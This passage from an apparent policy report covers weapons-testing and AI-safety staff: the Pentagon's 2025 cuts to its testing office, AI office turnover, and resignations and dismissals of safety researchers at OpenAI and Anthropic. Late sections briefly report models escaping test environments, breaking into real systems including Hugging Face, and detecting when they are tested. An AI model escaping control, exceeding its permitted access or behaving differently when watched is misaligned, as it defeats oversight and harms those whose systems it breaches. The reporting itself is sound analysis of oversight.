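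Test pilots are an exception. The Air Force has trained them at its own school for decades, and NASA has recruited many astronauts from among them. Their standing seems to come from their flying skill and the danger of the work, so it doesn't extend to the analysts who work out how many test flights are needed.

### Promotion parity laws

Congress first addressed this kind of problem for joint posts, in which officers work for an organisation that serves all the armed forces, such as the Joint Staff in Washington. Before 1986, ambitious officers tended to avoid these posts because their own service controlled promotions and favoured officers who had kept working within it.

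The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 set promotion targets for officers in joint posts. Officers on the Joint Staff were to be promoted, as a group, at least as often as officers on their own service's headquarters staff. For most other joint posts, the target was their service's average rate for that rank. Promotion boards that considered joint officers had to include at least one member serving in a joint post. The act also required officers to have a joint assignment before becoming a general or admiral, though this requirement could be waived.

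The Defense Acquisition Workforce Improvement Act of 1990 applied the idea to officers who develop and buy weapons, and counted testing as part of that work. Each service had to choose acquisition corps officers who were good enough that, as a group, they would be promoted at least as often as its line officers, who are eligible for command. The act also set minimum terms for important posts, including about four years for managers of major programmes.

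The 1990 law gives testers limited protection. It mainly covers members of the acquisition corps, and pilots on loan to an operational test agency often don't belong to the corps. The promotion target also applies to the corps as a whole, so the corps can meet it even if few testers are promoted. Suppose the average promotion rate for line officers is 70%, and 200 acquisition officers come up for promotion, 20 of them testers. If the board promotes five of the testers and 135 of the other 180 officers, the corps reaches 70%, although the testers' rate is 25%.

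A separate target for testers would be hard to enforce because the groups are small. If 20 testers each had the same 70% chance of promotion as everyone else, fewer than 70% of them would still be promoted in about two years out of five.

### Whether the laws worked

The Goldwater-Nichols Act changed behaviour. The Pentagon's reports to Congress show that officers on the Joint Staff generally met their promotion target, while the far more numerous officers in other joint posts missed theirs more often. In 2002, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon was still using waivers to promote about one in four of its new generals and admirals without the required joint experience.

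A service can meet a promotion target by treating joint officers more fairly or by giving joint posts to officers who would have been promoted anyway. Either would please Congress, which wanted better officers in these posts. Promotion rates alone can't prove that the quality of joint officers improved. A proper test would compare officers' records from before they took the posts. Senior commanders and people who worked on the act have said that quality improved markedly, which is plausible because ambitious officers now needed a joint tour, but the people praising the reform often had a stake in it. Critics also complained that some officers treated the tour as a mere requirement and left as soon as they could.

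The record for acquisition officers is worse. Auditors found that the managers of 39 major programmes begun after March 2001 had stayed an average of about 17 months, less than half the required time. In 2007 an independent commission led by Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, reported that the Army had no general's posts left for career contracting specialists, down from five in 1990. An officer in that field could benefit from equal promotion rates in the middle ranks but then have no higher post to move into. In 2015 Congress told the services to create careers that combined a combat specialty with acquisition, which suggests that the 1990 law had not solved the problem.

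These reviews cover programme managers and contracting officers, and the promotion targets don't require separate figures for testers, so it is unclear whether testers ever achieved parity in promotion. Of the two laws, Goldwater-Nichols gave officers the stronger reason to take an unfashionable post, because they needed one to reach the top ranks. No law requires officers to serve a tour in testing before they become generals.

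### The cuts of May 2025

Neither law protects civilians, who made up most of DOT&E's staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut on 27 May 2025 to 30 civilians, only one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to receive a layoff notice within seven days and go on paid leave. The existing senior executives went on leave immediately, and a Navy official took over as acting director. Contractors also had seven days to stop work.

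Reports of the cut range from about half to three-quarters of the staff because they start from different totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. CBS News reported 118 civilians, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

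| Starting figure | What it covers | Planned size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts | 30 | 76% |
| 118 | Civilians, according to CBS News | 30 | 75% |
| 106 | Filled civilian posts | 30 | 72% |
| 94 | Civilian and military staff, according to Military Times | 45 | 52% |

The counts of 118, 106 and 82 civilians can't all describe the same group on the same day. One possible reason for the gap is that some civilians in the office were on the payroll of the Army, Navy or Air Force, and Hegseth's memo sent them back to those services. Some may also have already accepted an offer to resign. The figures of 126 and 106 are the best to use because they come from an audit GAO did a year later.

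Even the lowest percentage is far above the Pentagon's average. The department cut about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025, more than 78,000 people, largely by encouraging resignations and hiring less, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). GAO also found that the department had not consistently analysed the effects of the cuts.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, and a temporary spending law halted layoffs across the government in November. Meanwhile, the office had started to grow again, reaching 45 civilian posts by September, and it still had 45 in January 2026. These are counts of posts, so they don't show how many of the original testers came back.

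### The posts missing from GAO's table

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the civilian posts by unit. Its last two columns add up to the totals that other accounts give, but its first adds up to 89 instead of 126. The table below includes the missing 37 posts.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
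| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Missing from GAO's table* | *37* | *0* | *0* |
| **Total** | **126** | **30** | **45** |

The missing posts most likely belonged to units that no longer exist. Vacancies can't explain the gap, because the table counts authorised posts whether or not anyone held them. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has a row in the table. The match may not be exact, since GAO describes the space and strategic warfare unit as new but gives it 14 posts in May 2025, which may include some from the abolished directorates.

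The omission makes the lasting damage look smaller than it was. A reader who adds up the rows would conclude that the office had lost 49% of its civilian posts by January 2026, when it had actually lost 64%.

The recovery has also been uneven. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, while land warfare has five posts, down from 19. An evaluator of armoured vehicles or rifles therefore has few colleagues left to learn from.

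### How many programmes the office dropped

The list of programmes whose testing DOT&E oversees had between 237 and 266 entries from fiscal 2021 to 2024. It then shrank by 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

GAO's table shows that 173 programmes were left on the list after the office removed some following Hegseth's order, and GAO's summary also gives 173 for 2025. Breaking Defense's article on the GAO report instead gives 173 as the number in May 2025, before the office removed 90, which would have left only 83. The "90" is evidently the difference between 265 and 173, rounded.

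Two other counts are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 two Democratic members of Congress said that the Pentagon had cut 94 programmes from a list of 251, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by POGO, which campaigns against government waste and misconduct, reports a fall from 251 to 152, but only for programmes whose operational testing the office oversees. The office also oversees live-fire testing, which measures how weapons and vehicles withstand real munitions. The list changes during the year too, so the starting figure depends on the date.

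The staff cuts don't explain every removal from oversight. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary, though it had just lost most of its staff, which gave it an obvious reason to do so. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the law requires oversight of the largest programmes but lets the office choose whether to add others. The programmes whose operational testing it dropped include the one developing the Army's new XM7 rifle.

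### The staff who stayed

The list of programmes shrank less than the workforce, so each remaining person has more to do. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 when it had 30 posts, and 3.8 with 45. To return to 2.1 with 45 posts, it would have to cut the list to about 95. These ratios are a rough guide because the posts include administrative staff and programmes vary widely in size.

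Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one area where knowledge was missing. These changes make it harder to keep specialists. Someone who spent years learning to assess radar jammers may now have to assess ships as well, with less time for each and a greater risk of signing a mistaken assessment.

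The staff also lost the support of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that had done much of their analysis, provided technical experts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. After its contract work for the office stopped, action officers couldn't access the data for about two months, while they were trying to take over their former colleagues' programmes. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

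The cuts also put careers at the institute at risk. Its president, a retired Air Force general, told staff that it couldn't keep its workforce at its current size without the money, CBS News reported. The institute's analysts weren't federal employees, so the government's count of abolished posts doesn't include them.

Most of the planned savings must have come from contracts. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, and the office's budget was about $377 million. Even if each of the 96 abolished posts cost $250,000 a year, they would account for only $24 million, or 8% of the saving.

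The reorganisation also removed senior posts from the career ladder. Each warfare area used to have a deputy director from the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the federal civil service. According to Military Times, this rank gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Action officers at GS-15, the highest ordinary federal grade, took on the deputy directors' duties in addition to their existing work. DOT&E's website lists five deputy directors as only "performing the duties of" the post. The director told GAO that he was trying to turn these jobs into supervisory GS-15 posts, which would give the holders authority over staff but not the old rank.

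An ambitious GS-15 tester now has to leave the office or hope for one of its very few top jobs. A tester who stays may have to tell a general that his weapon doesn't work, without the rank that used to back up such a message. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, quote GAO's finding that the senior deputies had also kept the office running smoothly between administrations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

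Warren and Norcross also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Terrill (2026) notes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money. The reports had let the public see what the testers found, so without them a tester has less to show a future employer.

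### Hegseth's reasons and the replies

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the Pentagon added that the change would return the office to the role Congress had given it and place more trust in the services. These arguments have some merit. The services already run the tests and write evaluations, so a second assessment takes time and money, and a soldier may be in more danger with an old weapon than with a new one that has a few faults. In November 2025 Hegseth made the trade-off explicit: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

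Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, replied that about 30 people couldn't do everything the law requires of it. The 2024 annual report alone was 498 pages long. The office's later growth to 45 civilian posts suggests he was right that 30 people were too few.

Another former senior official was less worried, telling Defense One in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services had robust test organisations of their own. A change in testing standards would be more serious, and the order didn't seem to include one. This argument is reasonable as long as the services keep testing properly when fewer people are checking. Action officers told GAO they feared that the services would use faster routes for buying weapons to avoid some tests. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only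 15 of about 110 programmes on one of these fast routes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

Sources told Defense News that the office's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield for the United States, had also helped to trigger the cuts (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). The sources were anonymous, and although the abolition of the directorate for missile defence fits their account, it also fits a plan to shrink the whole office.

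Nobody has shown that a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. GAO's warning about undetected faults rests largely on interviews with action officers, who know the work best but would also benefit from a bigger staff. Serious flaws can take years to appear, and the cuts shrank the office that would normally document them. Congress had ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but it was overdue by May 2026.

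### Testers for military AI

The usual career of a test officer is less suited to testing AI. The National Academies study found that the line between developmental and operational testing breaks down for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after troops start using it. Testing then has to continue as long as the system is in service. An officer on a two-year tour might assess several versions of a model and leave before anyone knows which of those assessments were right.

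In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had not built a service-wide group of AI experts and was testing AI with improvised methods. One speaker told the committee that testers were "not classically trained" for this work. The Air Force had thousands of experienced testers, a test pilot school and a test culture that the committee admired, but these had developed around testing aircraft.

The National Academies recommended that the Air Force identify who had AI testing skills and track them throughout their careers. It also recommended moving people with the right expertise into testing and placing some of them in operational units. A general or senior civilian would need the authority to make these changes, since nobody below the most senior leaders had it. These are sensible recommendations, and tracking would avoid the mistake of the Army's cyber force, whose records did not show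 shortages in particular jobs. But the committee's summary includes little about promotion, and a service could track its AI testers well and still not promote them.

The Pentagon as a whole had similar trouble. It planned to give AI jobs their own codes in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. A year before that deadline, GAO had received no further update. Until the Pentagon can identify its AI testers, it can't calculate how many of them leave.

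### Departures from the Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was supposed to help fill the gap. It brought several technology teams together in 2022 and produced guides and software for testing AI, which the National Academies committee urged the Air Force to adopt. The office both built AI systems and checked them, and an organisation chart from CDAO (2025) shows assurance and acquisition under the same deputy chief.

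By May 2025, many leaders of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had left or were about to. They included Bonnie Evangelista, the former acting deputy for acquisition and assurance, and the former heads of analytics and of a command-and-control project, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. The director of the Defense Digital Service, one of the teams that had formed the office, left with her staff. Later that year, DefenseScoop reported that the office had also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate.

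One official told DefenseScoop that people were leaving "either through the Trump administration’s workforce reduction efforts, or simply by choice". The government was paying employees to resign, and the office wouldn't say how many had accepted. Most of the people named built or managed systems, so their departures show turmoil in the office but not that testers were especially likely to leave.

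CDAO has since lost some of its standing. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it from the deputy defense secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO announced that this would speed up the use of AI, and its acting deputy chief, Andrew Mapes, said much the same in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had warned that the office would lose influence. The move resembles OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under research. An AI tester in the Pentagon could likewise gain from earlier contact with developers, but she also has one more layer of management between her and the people who make decisions.

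Douglas Matty, who became the office's chief in April 2025, left that December to work on Golden Dome (DefenseScoop, 2025). The office had three permanent chiefs between 2022 and the end of 2025, with acting chiefs in between.

In February 2026, the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts for "responsible AI", according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for making its AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. This is the best figure for safety staff, but it doesn't show whether people had left the other seven posts or the office had never filled them. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three staff. Other people in the services also check these systems, so the three didn't have to review them all. GAO's *Artificial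 Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommended that the office address its staffing needs for responsible AI.

Outsiders now know even less about the office. After the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's website listed only two leaders and that, according to an anonymous source, several senior jobs were empty. The source also said that the Army colonel in charge of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets and planning operations, had left that post. The Pentagon wouldn't say who is now in charge of Maven.

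## Dissent, dismissal and resignation in AI companies

AI companies don't publish attrition rates for their safety staff, but two data firms have estimated how well the companies keep employees in general.

### Retention at AI companies

The best-known retention estimates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) counted how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. These recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If a share *R* of them stayed for two years, annual attrition was about 1 − √*R*.

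Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and compared hires with departures, as Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied attrition per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 |
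| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

Zeki's ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately.

SignalFire relies on profiles that people write themselves, and someone who leaves without a new job may not update theirs for months. Its figures also don't cover 2026, since everyone in the sample had finished their second year by early 2025.

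Zeki's ratio is harder to interpret because a company that hires fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Suppose headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the company makes *r* hires per departure. Hires minus departures must equal the growth, so departures come to *g*/(*r* − 1) of the opening headcount. Dividing by the average headcount gives an attrition rate of

2*g* / ((*r* − 1)(2 + *g*)).

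According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With these growth rates, the formula gives attrition of about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. But in both firms' data, OpenAI's staff losses are well above Anthropic's.

SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology firms, including Alphabet and Meta, and gives no retention rate for any AI lab. OpenAI's 18% attrition is about twice the rate at those firms, but it covers only people in their first two years, when employees are most likely to leave.

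Neither firm separates safety staff from other employees. SignalFire's sample includes recruiters and lawyers, while Zeki's leaves out managers and so probably most heads of safety teams. Zeki does sort DeepMind's leavers by specialism, and found that 19.2% worked on language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of new arrivals. It could presumably do the same for safety, although many researchers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff" whether they build models or test them.

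### One researcher's count at OpenAI

The only published figure for staff losses from a safety group comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The group had shrunk by nearly half in less than a year.

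If each of the 30 independently had an 18% chance of leaving in a year, the probability of 14 or more leaving would be about 1 in 3,400. Kokotajlo may have overcounted, since he no longer worked there and had to decide who belonged to the group. Fortune named ten of those who left. Even if they were the only ones, the probability of at least that many leaving would be 3%.

So the group probably lost an unusual number of people, but the departures were not independent, since the superalignment team's two heads resigned in the same week. A count from one company in its most turbulent year is a poor guide to how often safety staff leave in general.

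Later accounts have changed the figure slightly. Obsolete's *End of an Era* says "more than half", slightly more than Kokotajlo's numbers imply. It also reports that OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 nearly a year later. On these figures, the AGI safety group shrank from about 4% of the company to about 1%. Kokotajlo didn't count other OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its existing models.

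### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives their complaints more time to work.

Exit and voice affect each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could leave, but someone who can leave easily may not bother to complain. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's examples included parents who move their children out of a declining state school, which then loses its most demanding critics. In an AI company, the evaluator most worried about poor testing may be the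 first to resign, leaving behind colleagues who are less concerned.

Hirschman also described a situation much like that of AI safety staff. Someone who resigns from an organisation that may harm the public can still be affected by that harm. The worse she expects things to get, the more she may feel obliged to stay and try to prevent it. One of his examples was the American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but kept their posts.

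In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers with the same fears about AI made different choices about whether to stay at the company. Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed.

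Fear of AI therefore doesn't predict who will resign. Whether someone thinks they can do more good inside the company than outside it may well matter more. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from his university, was a member of OpenAI's superalignment team when its leaders left in 2024. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he would spend his remaining months there doing his best for safety, for example by helping to deploy watermarks for AI-generated text.

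Leaving can be a way to complain. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days, far more attention than an internal memo could get, but he no longer has any say in how Anthropic trains its models. According to Goldman and Kahn (2024), Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, told the employees he left behind that they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them.

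### Shares and the right to criticise

Much of an AI researcher's pay consists of shares that vest, meaning that they become hers, over several years. Suppose she receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she gives up $600,000. If the company has grown quickly and its share price has tripled by then, she gives up $1.8 million.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares had vested, and told Axios that employees have to stay for six months (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology. This makes his sincerity more credible, though he still holds shares in OpenAI and could be sincere but mistaken.

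Staff who left OpenAI used to risk losing more money if they wanted to remain free to criticise it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The researcher in the example, who lost $600,000 by leaving, would have lost another $600,000 by keeping her right to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

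Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have existed. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In June 2024 it said that former staff could sell shares on the same terms as current staff. People can't easily sell shares in a private company unless the company arranges a sale.

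Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 the company said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that it wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

These changes removed a large penalty for speaking, but they also make it hard to compare public criticism over time. Someone who left OpenAI quietly in 2022 may have had no complaint, or may have signed an agreement not to make one. Public criticism could therefore have increased after May 2024 even if staff were no more unhappy than before.

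### Confidentiality and whistleblower law

Former employees still have to keep company secrets, and an evaluator often can't explain a danger without describing the system that poses it. American whistleblower laws have mostly protected people who report illegal conduct, but releasing a badly tested model may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for concerns and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

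California partly filled the gap with a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. They may alert the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act to a specific and substantial danger. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

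SB 53 is unusual because it gives safety staff more protection than their colleagues. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, probably wouldn't qualify, though he would still have the state's general protection for reporting violations of the law. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who talks to a journalist, and it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the bodies an employee may report to. A company evaluator who works with METR every day has to rely on her employer's rules about what she may tell it.

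### The reasons leavers gave

Eight people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 gave public or widely reported reasons. Only about half of them clearly had safety jobs.

| Person | Job | Safety job? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Yes, broadly | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of superalignment, OpenAI | Yes | Too little computing power, and products put before safety |
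| Brundage, October 2024 | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Partly, as a policy adviser | Limits on publishing, and a wish for independence |
| Cunningham, September 2025 | Economist, OpenAI | No | Tension between research and promoting the company |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Yes | A world in peril, and a wish to study poetry |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Partly | Advertising in ChatGPT |
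| Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher training models, Anthropic | No | Companies racing each other to superintelligence |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | Yes | Too little care as OpenAI moved from launch to launch |

Leike's complaint was partly practical. In posts quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" to do its research. In a public reply quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy.

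Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years. He objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish, and thought people dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from a company that sold it. But he left on good terms, as Meyer described in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). Altman had commented on drafts of his farewell post, and OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He encouraged others to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously.

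Tom Cunningham, whose subject was economics, made a complaint similar to Brundage's. In a farewell message quoted by TechBriefly (2026), he described a conflict between doing rigorous analysis and informally promoting OpenAI.

Mrinank Sharma's reasons are the hardest to classify. In his resignation letter, he wrote about AI, biological weapons and other crises, and about how hard it was for him and for Anthropic to act on their values. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users tell the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages.

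Coxon and David Robinson both left after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had escaped test environments and broken into real computer systems. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that competition would lead it to do so. He was also disturbed that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. According to PBS, he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

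Robinson, by contrast, criticised how OpenAI was already working. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company had thrived by "trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that this was no longer good enough, citing the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

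Several of these accounts fit Lee and Mitchell's theory that a jarring event often sets off a resignation. For Hitzig the event was the advertising, and for Robinson and Coxon the escapes were at least part of it. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he had already been thinking of leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo felt there was no turning back. He still waited until April to leave, and later regretted not going sooner. Like most evidence for the theory, these accounts come from people who had already decided to leave.

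### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

Both sides agree on some of the facts. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling information and wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

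The researchers deny that they broke any clear policy. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He says the stated reason was how he communicated with METR, and that he never received it in writing. In the letter, he and his colleagues write that OpenAI was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he did his best to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

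Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email belonging to an executive, but says it was an accident. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They also mention a rumour about a leaked board memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

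OpenAI has not published its evidence against the three safety researchers it dismissed. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

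Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. An outside lawyer could check whether this happened by looking at how OpenAI treated other staff who had shared similar information, such as a product manager who told a commercial partner too much. OpenAI could give the lawyer the relevant records without publishing them.

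Whatever the motive for these dismissals, strict secrecy also puts safety staff at more risk of being fired than people who train models, who rarely need to discuss them with outsiders. Korbak's job was to answer METR's questions about a serious failure, so he had far more chances to reveal too much.

The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive information, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns. Two disputes are too few to establish a pattern, especially since outsiders don't know how many model developers OpenAI has dismissed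 for leaks.

### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

Korbak and colleagues claim that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This is plausible whoever is right about the facts. In the discussion of reporting lines, the evaluator whose manager had no stake in the launch needed to be only 8% sure of a suspected flaw to report it. Suppose she now thinks raising a concern carries a 1% chance of dismissal, which would cost her £300,000 in lost pay and shares. This adds £3,000 to the expected cost of reporting and raises her threshold to 33%.

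An employee acts on her own estimate of the danger, so unclear rules can silence people the company would never have punished. Publishing the exact rule that the three broke would reassure everyone who had not broken it. The letter asks OpenAI to do something close to this by stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asks the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access, and not to make its models harder to monitor.

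The evidence for the claimed effect is weak so far. The letter doesn't describe any particular concern that someone kept quiet about, and the dismissed staff who wrote it have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. OpenAI's staff had also been quite outspoken shortly before. According to the letter, 394 of them signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, because the company can hardly dismiss everyone who signs.

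OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October, though a fall might also mean there were fewer problems. To help distinguish the two explanations, the company could survey staff anonymously about whether they had decided against raising a concern or consulting an outside expert, and why.

### Turnover, money and exhaustion

Safety researchers might be leaving simply because AI researchers of every kind are changing jobs. In August 2026, Google DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other leading researchers to a startup. Four co-founders of Thinking Machines, a company set up by former OpenAI staff, left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that at least two other researchers were leaving Thinking Machines in January 2026.

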